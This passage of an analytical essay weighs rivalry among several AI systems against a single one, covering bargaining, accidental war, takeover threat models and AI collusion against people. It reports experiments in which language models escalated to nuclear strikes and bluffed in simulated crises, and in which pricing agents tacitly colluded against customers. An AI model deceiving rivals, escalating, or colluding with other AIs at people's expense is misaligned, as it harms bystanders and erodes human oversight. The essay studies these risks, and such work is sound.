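Most proposed remedies aim to make incompatible commitments less likely or less destructive. Clifton lists one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, for rivals who disagree about what is fair. Suppose B thinks that 0.6 for A is fair, and A demands 0.68. B accepts only 55 per cent of the time and otherwise fights. On average A then gets 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.599, slightly less than if it had asked for 0.6, so it gains nothing by being greedy. If A's demand was an honest mistake, the two will still probably avoid war, but a 45 per cent chance of war is high for a disagreement over 0.08 of the prize.

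The AIs could also make their commitments conditional. Each could add a clause committing it to a second round of bargaining under different rules, and a third if necessary, if its demands turn out to clash with its rival's. This works if both include the clause and neither makes tougher demands in the first round because it knows a second will follow.

A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change that leaves both sides better off however the bargaining goes. For example, the rivals might tell their negotiators to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace any war with a simulated one and give the prize to the simulated winner. If this cut the damage to each side from 0.1 to 0.01, both would be better off than in a real war whenever negotiations failed. Both sides must trust the simulation, and the negotiators must keep bargaining as if war were as destructive as before, or they will choose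 it more often.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Designers would give an AI an extra concern about something harmless, such as whether anyone simulates clouds, and make it respond to threats to simulate clouds just as it would to threats against people. A rival that wanted to extort something could then threaten to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the rival believes the concern is real and has no reason to prefer the harmful threat.

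If war did start, both sides could still gain by limiting it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies base such expectations on familiar boundaries like coastlines, the protection of civilians and the taboo on nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that people and AIs would lack shared boundaries, because an AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. Two AIs would be more alike, since each would have data centres, power supplies and backup copies, and they could agree to leave each other's backups alone. But they would have no tradition of doing so and would need to settle the rules before fighting began.

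All these schemes depend on both sides disliking war. Clifton also considers AIs that are spiteful, that enjoy risk, or that would rather punish a rival forever than accept a poor settlement. Outright spite seems unlikely, but a milder form could come from training. If developers select whichever system scores highest relative to its opponents, a system can win by harming the others as well as by doing better itself. Harm to the rival then makes up for part of what the system loses in a war, and the bargaining range shrinks. Developers could avoid this by rewarding each system's own score instead of its rank, at least where that doesn't make their product less competitive.

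### War by accident

A war could also start by accident, if one system makes an error and another takes it for an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. An automatic system might have passed the warning on. An automatic threat of retaliation is credible because nobody can call it off, but that also makes it dangerous when the alarm is false.

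Suppose that an AI's sensors catch 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If real attacks come on one day in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of alarms are genuine. In a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might rise to one in a thousand, and about half of alarms would then be genuine. The AI would therefore have more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, even though its sensors were no more accurate.

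A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In calm times, an alarm from both would be genuine about 91 per cent of the time, and an alarm from only one would almost always be false. But checking takes time, and it adds little if both sensors make the same errors. Goldstein notes that people make more mistakes when they decide quickly, and that fast AIs could force people to hurry. Two AIs would not have that problem, since both could think through a warning in less time than a person takes to read it. They could also exchange explanations and supporting records within milliseconds. But such a check would have to take less time than an attack, and a cyberattack might also take milliseconds.

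The risk of accidental war also rises with the number of rivals. If each of five systems watches the other four for signs of attack, there are 20 pairings in which one system could misread another. If each pairing had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a war, the chance of at least one accidental war within a century would be about 18 per cent. With two systems, it would be about 2 per cent.

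The best protection is to make it safe for an AI to wait before responding to an alarm. An AI that could survive a first strike and still retaliate would lose little by checking the alarm for another hour, but one that expected to be helpless within a second would have to decide immediately. Secure backups would therefore reduce the danger from false alarms as well as from deliberate first strikes.

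### Language models in simulated crises

In one of the first large experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each lead an imaginary nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences after each turn. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios, which began peacefully, with an invasion and with a cyberattack.

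All five models escalated to some degree, often in hard-to-predict ways, and tended to start arms races. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The worst behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

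In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts to play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models simulated people with extreme attitudes poorly.

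Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and do something else. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, although some reduced the level of violence.

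Several of Payne's results resemble what the theory predicts. The models bluffed and tried to work out whether their opponents were bluffing. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats believable. This fits Clifton's warning that a better ability to make commitments could make things worse. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when a deadline approached, much as a declining power might when its last chance to act is running out. In 86 per cent of the games, at least one action went further than the player intended, so opponents often had to respond to escalation that nobody had chosen.

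There were only 21 games, and the 95 per cent figure comes from 20 of them. A larger problem is that the models were playing roles. They were trained on many novels, histories and strategy books in which crises escalate, so a plausible continuation of such a story may be better evidence of what those books contain than of what a model would do with real weapons. The models may also have identified the scenario as one in which nobody could get hurt. The designers chose the scenario, the available actions and the definition of winning, and a different set of actions might have led to more peaceful outcomes.

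The experiments are most useful as a warning about current models. A general who asked one of these models for advice in a crisis might well get an aggressive answer, and the safety training that makes a model polite to customers does not reliably make it cautious when it plays a president. The experiments are much weaker evidence about superintelligent systems, which would have their own goals and something to lose.

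These simulations also leave out abilities that might set AIs apart from states. Payne's players could make statements to each other, but they could not read each other's code, send copies to negotiate, or sign a treaty that enforced itself. In this respect they were like the governments of 1914. Researchers could run the same crises with and without these abilities to see whether the models used them to make peace or to make more effective threats.

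## What rivalry between AI systems would mean for people

A war between AI systems could kill people who had no part in it. Even without a war, rival systems would keep making deals and competing for resources, and people could gain or lose a great deal from both. The systems might seek people as allies, or they might agree to divide people's property among themselves. An AI that used some of its resources to benefit people might fall behind a rival that used none.

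### People as allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one partly because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same.

How much influence a weak party has depends on how power is spread among the others. Suppose whichever side has more than half of all power gets its way. If two AIs have 45 per cent each and people have 10, neither AI can win alone, but either can win with people's help. People then have as much influence as either AI, even though each AI has more than four times their power. Now suppose there are three AIs, with 35, 30 and 25 per cent. People still have 10 per cent, but their support is worth nothing, because any two AIs already have a majority and no single AI can reach one with only people's help.

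Just after a hand-off, people might still have a lot to offer an AI ally, because they would own most of the land and staff the ports, mines and power stations. They would have less to offer as the AIs built their own factories and power stations, so an alliance would become less valuable to people each year unless they got something lasting from it.

The history of small states is also less comforting than it first appears. Great powers sometimes kept the peace by making matching gains at the expense of others. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, and Poland's weakness made it convenient to trade. Between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of it among themselves in three stages.

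People would be in a stronger position if one of the rivals cared about them for its own reasons. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, a tenth of a large population of AIs are aligned and act as people's advocates. If the AIs divided the solar system according to power, the advocates could claim a tenth of it. That would be ample, since a tenth of the sun's output is about 200 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the other AIs would have nine tenths of the power and other plans for the Earth, and they would bargain with the advocates only if the advocates were strong enough.

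### Deals that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect AIs that can bargain with one another to leave people out of their deals. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths are split into warring factions, which suits the children. They pay informers from a chest of treasure, but this works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

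Rival AIs can have an incentive to take people's resources together even if they don't like each other or want similar things. If two AIs each have 45 per cent of the world's resources and people have 10, the AIs can split people's share and have 50 per cent each, a ninth more than before. The gain is larger if they would otherwise spend resources competing for people's favour.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob people without losing the trust of other AIs, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore people's without contradiction. They might also have ways of building trust that people cannot use, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly designing a new AI to represent them both. A person invited to help design that AI could not tell an honest proposal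 from a fraudulent one.

One objection is that an AI with strange goals has no more in common with another such AI than with people, and could as easily join people against its rival. Countries with little in common have often allied against a third. Yudkowsky answers that an alliance depends on each side predicting the other well enough to rely on a deal, whether or not their goals are similar, and that people could not predict a superintelligence that well. His conclusion therefore depends on AIs being much better at verifying each other than people are at verifying AIs. That seems likely in the long run, but in the early years two independently trained systems might trust each other no more than they trusted people.

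Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks many AI researchers assume, without a good argument, that AIs would collude. In his view, AIs collude easily when they are few, have similar histories and aims, can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and have a plan that can succeed even if a few of them defect. Collusion is much harder when there are many AIs with different knowledge and opposed objectives, and when a single defector can ruin the plan.

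The last condition matters a great deal. Suppose that 20 AIs consider a plot against people, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The plot succeeds only 12 per cent of the time if a single refusal ruins it, but about 99 per cent of the time if any 15 of the 20 can carry it out. To protect people, an AI that objected would therefore have to be able to stop the others or warn somebody who could.

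Drexler is mainly concerned with AIs that answer questions for people, and people can choose what such systems know and whom they talk to. But systems with lasting authority over the world would meet several of his conditions for easy collusion if there were about ten of them, they talked freely, and they expected to deal with each other for centuries. His argument gives good reason to doubt that collusion is inevitable, but less reason to expect that rivals would avoid it after people handed them that authority.

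### Language models that keep prices high

No experiment has tested whether AIs would bargain at people's expense in this way. The closest case that has been measured is price-fixing, in which sellers gain by agreeing not to compete and customers pay higher prices.

The best-known experiment is by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two language-model agents each set the price of one firm's product, which cost 1 per unit to make, for 300 rounds. If each firm maximised only its current-round profit, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents saw both firms' prices, and their own sales and profits, for the last 100 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding, and they could communicate only through their prices.

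Agents running on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and some charged more than a monopolist would. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 two years later, in February 2026, the agents still priced above the competitive level. Their average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on prices. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more charged about 1.69 on average, less than agents whose instructions stressed profit again. To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound some of the games and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged substantially more. The prospect of retaliation seems to have helped keep prices high, as a secret agreement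 does in a human cartel.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test how much differences between the sellers matter. A patient agent had instructions to value future profits, while a short-sighted one gave most weight to present profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents with equal data | 22% |
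| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results fit Drexler's conditions quite well. Unequal patience and unequal information weakened the collusion, and five sellers could not sustain it within the experiment. But three sellers raised prices more than two did, although they took longer. Unequal ability hardly helped customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A world with one leading AI and several weaker ones might settle into the same arrangement.

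Real sellers would often use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers run by different combinations of cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with 20 runs per combination. Lee's index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Markets of four Claude agents averaged 0.79, four Gemini agents 0.72 and four DeepSeek agents 0.24.

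Mixing two models did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers made more profit in markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents, which averaged 0.92, than in markets with either model alone. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 overall and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one agent of each kind, at 0.02, was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Even there, three of the 20 runs ended near monopoly profits and seven in partial collusion, so customers could not have relied on that mix to prevent collusion.

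People do not necessarily benefit when AIs fail to coordinate with one another. The GPT agents' score of −0.15 looks like a sign of fierce competition, but their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. So many customers stopped buying that the sellers lost profit too. Customers would have been better off facing a cartel that charged the monopoly price.

The choice of model alone does not determine the outcome either. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Other agents worked from summaries and only occasionally updated the probabilities used to draw their prices at random. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they faced agents like themselves. In *Strategic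 Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) had agents choose how much of several products to sell, rather than set prices, and the agents divided the products between them.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was much simpler than a language model.

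These agents were instructed to make money, and they harmed customers without any hostility toward them. The experiments show that AIs can reach an arrangement that harms a third party without communicating and without a plot that anyone could expose. They are much weaker evidence about whether AIs would seize people's property. Raising a price is a small step that a seller can quickly reverse. The simulated customers could also do nothing except buy less, whereas real people can complain to a regulator or change the law for as long as they control it.

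### When looking after people costs growth

People could also lose out if the AIs never cooperated. Suppose two AIs start out the same size. One doubles every period, while the other gives up 5 per cent of its growth factor to look after people, so it multiplies by 1.9 instead of 2. After 14 periods, the AI that looks after people is slightly less than half the size of its rival, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. After 45 periods it is about a tenth of the size, and after 90 periods about a hundredth.

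After the first 14 periods, the kinder AI is about 8,000 times its original size, and the people in its care could be far richer than anyone today. Its relative decline is harmful only if the larger AI can use its size against the smaller one, by conquering it, outbidding it for land and energy, or outvoting it. If people had strong defences and plenty of room to grow, they might hardly notice that they were falling behind.

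As in the earlier comparison of the American and Chinese economies, a small handicap matters much less when growth is slow. If kindness reduced an economy's growth by a twentieth, from 3 per cent a year to 2.85 per cent, that economy would take about 475 years to fall to half the size of a rival that started out equal. Human societies have kept pensions, parks and many inefficient customs partly because growth has been so slow. Among AIs that doubled in size every month, a similar handicap could leave the kinder AI far smaller than its rivals within a few years.

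### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, makes a general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates partly because of those traits. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and the more successful ones are copied more often. Hendrycks therefore expects selection to favour AIs that increase their own influence, even at people's expense.

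"Selfish" here describes behaviour, and the AI need not have selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which summarises the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs which happen to be harder to understand. The first AI may only have been trying to help, but it has still reduced people's control. If the new AIs sell well, there will be more like them.

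In nature, selection also produces cooperation, for instance among relatives and among animals that return favours. Hendrycks doubts that this would help people much, because AIs would be more closely related to other AIs than to people and would gain more from trading favours with each other.

People now do most of the selecting of which AIs get built and copied, and customers tend to drop a product that openly works against them. This favours AIs that are useful, or at least seem so. After a hand-off, AIs would do the selecting, and the pressure to please people would weaken. The argument therefore applies more strongly to the world after a hand-off than to the industry of 2026.

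The argument from natural selection is also stronger for many AIs than for a few. Animals can't prevent errors in the copying of their genes, but an AI could copy its goals exactly and check every successor against the original. Ten careful systems might keep their goals unchanged for a very long time. That would keep a system that cares about people from gradually ceasing to care, but it wouldn't protect that system from a rival that had been indifferent to people from the start. Selection could act on the difference between the two even if neither system's goals ever changed.

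### Harm that no system intends

In a 2021 post, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could end badly. In his story, companies use AI first to assist their managers and then to replace them. Companies with fewer people in charge make decisions faster, so they win business from the others. They increasingly trade with other automated companies, because they respond just as quickly. Eventually they form what Critch calls a production web, a network that mines, manufactures and trades mostly for its own members. The network gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as clean water and breathable air.

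No machine in the story tries to hurt anyone. Critch argues that the process does not depend on any particular participant. If one company slowed down to protect people, another would take its customers and the web would keep growing. Researchers who studied a single company's AI might find it doing exactly what the company asked for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes a later account by Critch and Stuart Russell, in which the automated industries become sufficient "to fully sustain a non-human economy".

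The story doesn't explain why the owners let this happen. If the companies' AIs served their owners, the owners could tell them to stop before the air ran out, and well-informed AIs would have warned them years earlier. The owners might be unable to agree on who should stop first, or they might no longer understand what their companies do. Or the AIs might serve the company's growth more faithfully than they serve any person. All three are quite possible, but only the first is purely a failure of coordination, since the other two are partly failures of alignment.

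Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. All three have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep enough of his subjects alive and willing to work. If AIs filled these roles instead, people might keep the right to vote but lose much of what made rulers listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. They hardly tax their citizens, so they can often ignore them.

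The losses would also reinforce one another. As wealth moved to automated companies, they could buy more political influence and pay for more of what people read and watch. Voters might then support laws that moved still more wealth to these companies. A country that resisted by keeping people in jobs or in the army would fall behind countries that did not. All this could happen without any AI seizing power, so there might never be a moment when people could see that they had to act.

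This account assumes that AI keeps improving while people's position gets worse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption they share. This assumption may be wrong, because a society that stopped serving its members might have riots, bans or a financial collapse that also delayed AI progress. Such disruption would be painful, but it would give people a second chance. This protection would last only while data centres still depended on a working human society.

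### Growing first and spending later

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, as someone who warned early that disaster could come slowly. Christiano has also given one of the best reasons to think that aligned AIs could keep up with misaligned ones. In a 2019 essay, he considers a world in which people and AIs aligned with them control 99 per cent of resources and misaligned AIs control the rest. The aligned AIs can copy any plan the misaligned ones use to gain influence, so they should be able to keep about 99 per cent. He calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption".

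Applied to selection, it means an aligned AI need not spend 5 per cent of its growth on people in every period. It can invest everything now, just as a selfish AI would, and spend the proceeds on people once the race is over. Until then it might behave almost exactly like an AI that doesn't care about people.

The AI could not postpone everything, since people have to eat in the meantime, but feeding them takes a roughly fixed amount of resources. Suppose this lowers the AI's growth factor by 5 per cent in the first period. If the AI roughly doubles in size each period and people's needs stay the same, the reduction is 2.5 per cent in the second period, 1.25 per cent in the third, and so on. The AI ends up permanently about 10 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Selection is therefore a much greater threat to an AI that gives people a constant share of a growing economy than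 to one that keeps them at a fixed standard of living.

The plan has demanding conditions, and Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. Aligned AIs must start out with most of the power, because copying a rival's strategy only preserves the existing shares. If they begin with 1 per cent, they keep 1 per cent. Aligned AIs must also be as capable as misaligned ones. If aligning a new model takes an extra six months, misaligned AIs can skip those six months, a strategy that aligned ones can't copy.

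An AI that cares about people is also vulnerable because it has to protect their bodies from viruses and poisoned air. An AI that doesn't care about them can threaten to release either and has nothing comparable to lose, so it might win concessions out of all proportion to its power. The aligned AI's owners must also be patient, but shareholders and voters may want their share now. And somebody must be able to tell when the race is over. If a new rival could always appear, the time for spending might never come, and people would have to trust for centuries that an AI giving them little intended to give them more.

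### Property and the law

Law lets people who could not win a fight keep what they own. Robin Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether both live under the same laws. AIs would need property and contracts to deal with one another. If the same laws protected people's property, an AI that violated those protections would weaken rules it also depended on.

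Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a related proposal for people and misaligned AIs of at least human ability. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can.

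The AIs and people could not keep the peace by signing a contract, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. They could, however, make many small contracts, such as exchanging computing time for a cure for one type of cancer. Suppose that this trade is worth 200 a year to each side, and that each side values a given year's trade at 95 per cent of the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 4,000, which raises the value of peace to 7,000 for each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace the better choice only for a side that expects the other to keep it, and trade alone cannot create that expectation.

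Salib and Goldstein are much less hopeful about bare protections, such as a right for AIs not to be switched off. The stronger side gives something up to grant such a right and gets nothing in return, so the weaker side has reason to doubt that the right will last. The same reasoning would apply to people after a hand-off, when they would be the weaker side. A rule that AIs must not harm people would be fragile unless the AIs cared about people or got something from them.

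Much depends on whether people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they would for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing chips or do cleaning worth $50 an hour, while a person can do cleaning worth $20 an hour. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gains by designing chips and paying a person to clean.

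The example works only while AI labour is scarce. If the owner can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, including the robot, that copy will do the cleaning. A person takes two and a half hours to do what the copy does in one, so nobody would pay a person more than 40 cents an hour. Trade could still benefit both sides at some wage, as in standard economic theory, but a person could starve on that wage. The land that grew the person's food might also be worth more to an AI for solar panels. People who owned land or shares in AI companies could live on the income, but they would depend on the law to protect their property, and their labour would give the AIs little reason to uphold that law.

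Somebody must also enforce the law. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, started from the idea that people need general rules because they forget things, favour their friends and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. Two superintelligences might settle each dispute on its merits in a fraction of a second, without needing a court that people could also use.

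Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of mice in a city where the law gives mice most of the property and requires humans to obey them. Such a city would be very unlikely to keep those laws for long, though nobody can say exactly when they would change. The comparison is strongest when all the AIs are far stronger than people and similar in strength to one another, because they could then exclude people from the law's protection without any of them fearing that it would be excluded too.

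AIs of unequal power would have more to fear from taking people's property. In the earlier example, once the three AIs had divided people's 10 per cent, the two strongest could combine against the third. The third might foresee this and defend people's property to protect its own. The law would therefore be much more likely to protect people if there were many AIs of widely different ability, with no obvious gap between the weakest AI and the most capable people, than if there were a few equally powerful superintelligences.

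### Rules that bind every competitor

An AI that looks after people is at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals are free not to. If every AI had to spend 5 per cent of its growth on people, none would fall behind the rest. Laws against child labour work the same way. A factory owner who disliked employing children might have gone out of business by refusing alone, but lost little once all his competitors had to refuse too. Plan A's limits on growth would have a similar effect between countries.

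Such a rule could survive some cheating if someone was watching for it. An AI that secretly spent nothing on people would need about 90 periods to grow as large as all the others together if it began with 1 per cent of the world's resources, or about 43 if it began with 10 per cent. Unlike a surprise attack, this cheating would bring only slow gains at first, so the others could punish it while they were still much stronger. They would have much less time if the cheating AI used the resources it saved to develop a weapon or a better way of learning.

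But the AIs must want the rule. It would help if most of them cared about people a little and feared only that they would fall behind their rivals if they alone helped people. If none of them cared, people would have to impose the rule before the hand-off, while they still controlled the chips and the courts, and the AIs would need some reason not to repeal it afterwards. All the leading developers would have to accept the rule at about the same time, so governments would face much the same problem of trust as with a treaty.

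The ability to jointly uphold such a rule is also hard to separate from the ability to fix prices. In both cases, each AI gives up an immediate advantage because it expects the others to do the same and to punish it if it doesn't. Making AIs too different or too suspicious to form a cartel against people would probably also make it harder for them to agree to protect people. Human competition law forbids cartels but allows common safety standards. Applying the same distinction to AIs requires an authority that can tell the two kinds of agreement apart and that the AIs obey.

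## How several AI systems compare with a single one

Whether people would be safer with several rival AIs or with one depends largely on how likely each AI is to be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two cases by imagining that every new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. With a hundred independent AIs, for example, the number of aligned ones would be between 4 and 16 about 97 per cent of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a population that is reliably about one-tenth aligned to a 10 per cent chance that the only surviving AI is aligned.

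They are right only if it is enough for a tenth of the AIs to be aligned. They write that people could survive as long as a "critical mass" of AIs was aligned, but they don't say how large it must be. Its size matters a great deal in a world of ten AIs. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for different sizes, assuming that whether one AI is aligned is independent of whether the others are.

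| | Each AI 10% likely to be aligned | Each AI 90% likely to be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 10% | 90% |
| Ten AIs, one aligned AI is enough | 65% | almost 100% |
| Ten AIs, at least three must be aligned | 7% | almost 100% |
| Ten AIs, at least six must be aligned | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| Ten AIs, all must be aligned | almost 0% | 35% |

When alignment usually fails, ten AIs are much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect people from the other nine. They are slightly more dangerous than one if protection takes three aligned AIs, and almost hopeless if it takes six. When alignment usually works, ten AIs are safer than one if eight aligned AIs can protect people, which gives a 93 per cent chance of a good outcome. They are more dangerous than one if protection takes nine, which lowers that chance to 74 per cent, or all ten. If protection takes six, ten AIs are safer than one only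 when each has more than about a 58 per cent chance of being aligned.

The critical mass of aligned AIs depends mainly on the offence-defence balance. If defence is easy, one aligned AI could shelter people in its own territory, whatever the other AIs' goals. If attack is easy, even nine aligned AIs might not be able to stop a misaligned tenth. The AIs' relative strength also matters, because an aligned AI far weaker than its rivals adds little towards the critical mass.

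The table also assumes that the AIs do not share flaws. If a flaw affects either all ten AIs or none of them, the chance of a good outcome is again 10 per cent, however many aligned AIs people need. Bensinger and colleagues expect present methods to have roughly this kind of flaw. Today's models make similar mistakes, which is some further reason to expect shared flaws, although a model can give wrong answers without having wrong goals.

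The truth may lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment is hard, so that each AI has only a 2 per cent chance of being aligned, and a 10 per cent chance that it is easy, so that each has an 82 per cent chance. Each AI still has a 10 per cent chance overall. Compared with ten AIs whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 65 to 26 per cent, but the chance that at least six are rises from 0.015 to 9.8 per cent. Shared causes of failure therefore worsen people's odds if one aligned AI is enough, but improve them if a majority is needed.

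These figures leave out war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars could kill people as bystanders even if many of the AIs were aligned, and that it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. The risk of war that would make a single AI safer depends on how likely each AI is to be aligned. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and one aligned AI is enough, ten AIs are safer than one unless the chance of a war that kills everyone exceeds about 85 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance and six aligned AIs are enough, a 10 per cent chance of such a war makes the single AI safer. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add up to that in about a century. Better alignment methods would therefore strengthen the case for a single AI, unless they also made war between AIs much less likely.

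### What a singleton could settle

A good singleton would have no rivals to fight, and Bostrom argued in 2005 that it could also solve problems that independent powers may never solve for themselves. One such problem is arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. Suppose ten powers each spend 20 per cent of their output on weapons. If they all cut this to 2 per cent, their relative strength would stay the same and each would have over a fifth more to spend on other things, but a power that cut its spending alone would be in danger. A singleton would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals to arm against.

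A singleton could also change which AIs multiply. If selection favoured AIs that neglected people, the singleton could tax those AIs until neglecting people no longer helped them multiply. It could also prevent extreme inequality, provided people set it up before anyone gained a decisive advantage. A singleton that formed because one company or country had won a race might instead make that inequality permanent.

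In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they could not put one back if they did.

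Bostrom's main example concerns nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a government can easily produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, since scientists elsewhere would have found it too, and they could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder even if certain to be caught. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean more than 8,000 people willing to destroy a city.

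Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing forbidden things, there is no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

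Leaving this condition would take two new abilities. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI watching for suspicious activity. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. The other is global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking each other. Better policing at home would not prevent an attack if a weapon let whichever state struck first win safely, because the state itself would then have a reason to attack.

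Ten rival superintelligences might be very good at policing their own territories. But one careless system would endanger all the others, because an engineered virus can spread across borders. Policing also would not remove any system's own reasons to strike first. The argument for a singleton, or for a treaty strong enough to count as one, is therefore clearer when the threat is first-strike weapons than when it is lone terrorists.

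It also suggests that a handful of AIs would be much safer than a multitude. Bostrom notes that when actors can each do something alone, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows, even if they all mean well. If 1,000 independent AIs could each publish the design of a weapon, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it would help defenders, the chance of publication would be over 99 per cent. With ten AIs, it would be about 5 per cent.

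Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue that rival powers may not unite even when the danger is plain. Both superpowers knew that they could destroy each other, and at the peak they had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. Disarming could have saved more than $10 trillion, but decades of effort achieved only a little disarmament. Superintelligent AIs might negotiate better than the superpowers did, but they would have less time, because a new weapon might spread within days, while worldwide surveillance or a treaty takes years to set up.

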